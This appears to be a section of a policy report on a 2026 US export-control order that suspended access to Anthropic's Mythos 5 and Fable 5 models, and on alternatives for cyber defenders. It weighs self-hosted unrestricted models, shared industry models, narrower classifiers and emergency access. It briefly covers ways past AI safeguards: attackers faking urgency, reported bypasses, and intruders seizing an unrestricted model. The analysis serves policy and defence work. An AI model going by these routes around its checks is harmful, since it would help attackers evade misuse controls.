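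Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos could still use an older model, Mythos Preview. These firms kept a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, while ordinary customers lost Fable 5, which had a wide safety margin.

The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Three of the department's published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had also indicated that using software remotely isn't an export. The letter cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown says the models' reported abilities give this worry some factual basis, but it finds no precedent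 for applying such a rule to every foreigner regardless of country. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Members of Congress also had questions about the order, which they described in a June 18 letter as an apparently significant new application of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

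Commerce officials presented the episode as a security problem handled quickly. Spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users when he withdrew the controls on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to proactively look for and address security risks.

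Many defenders thought the order did more harm than good. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* includes a warning that blunt restrictions can slow patching and split multinational teams. These objections are credible because weaker models could reproduce the findings that prompted the order, so attackers probably lost little. But nobody has measured how many repairs the suspension delayed, and most of Anthropic's other models remained available.

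Verification helped some users regain access sooner. On June 26, the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. Anthropic and the government could agree on a list of known organizations, while hundreds of millions of ordinary users had to wait. But the list also gave the government a way to control access. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations even after the controls ended.

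### Alternatives to verified access

Defenders can prepare for refusals and suspensions in several ways. Providers could also reduce the need for verification.

| Approach | Main cost | New risk | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted model prepared in advance | Hardware and skilled staff | No provider watches for misuse | Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in one incident |
| Shared model for an industry | Joint funding and management | A single failure affects every member | None; it is a proposal |
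| Narrower classifiers | Expert rules, retraining and testing | More harmful requests may get through | Fewer interventions in Anthropic's tests; effect on attackers unknown |
| Emergency access | Staff available at all hours | Attackers can fake an emergency | No published trials |

A self-hosted model is the best protection against a sudden loss of access, because no provider or government can switch off a company's own copy. The company also chooses its own safeguards, which Cisco Talos considers the main advantage of self-hosting. But the company then has to watch for misuse by its employees, and an intruder who takes over its machines may get an unrestricted model.

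Renting machines from a hosting company is cheaper than buying them, but Talos warns that dedicated capacity is often scarce. A customer who uses shared machines instead may encounter the hosting company's filters again. A security team can test the substitute model on logs from an old incident to find such problems in advance and see how much worse its answers are than those of the team's usual model.

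Talos also suggests that an industry could pay for one unrestricted model and share it. If 100 hospitals each had a 10% chance of a break-in per year, and each response took a week, together they would need the shared system for about 10 weeks a year on average. A system that could handle three responses at once would almost always be enough if the break-ins were independent. But a flaw in software they all use could lead 40 hospitals to need it on the same day. The hospitals would also have to decide who may join and what members may do, so they would be running their own verified access program.

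Narrower classifiers help defenders who never apply for verified access, including foreign maintainers and hospitals with no security staff. Opus 5's classifiers interrupt far less work than Fable 5's did, though Anthropic could narrow them partly because Opus 5 is less capable of building attacks. For the most capable models, providers could start by loosening restrictions on incident response, where AI help favors defenders most, and limit exploit development to verified users.

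Emergency access would give an unverified organization temporary help while it is under attack. A provider could limit the help to analyzing logs and malware, keep records, and end the access after a few days. Staffing such a service looks feasible for a large provider, since Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for reported bypasses.

Attackers would try to exploit it, since faking urgency is a common way to get past checks. But with the damage figures used earlier for an urgent request during a break-in, helping is worthwhile on average unless more than a third of applicants are attackers. Calling a phone number from a public business register would take minutes and stop many impostors, though not an intruder who already controls the victim's phone system.
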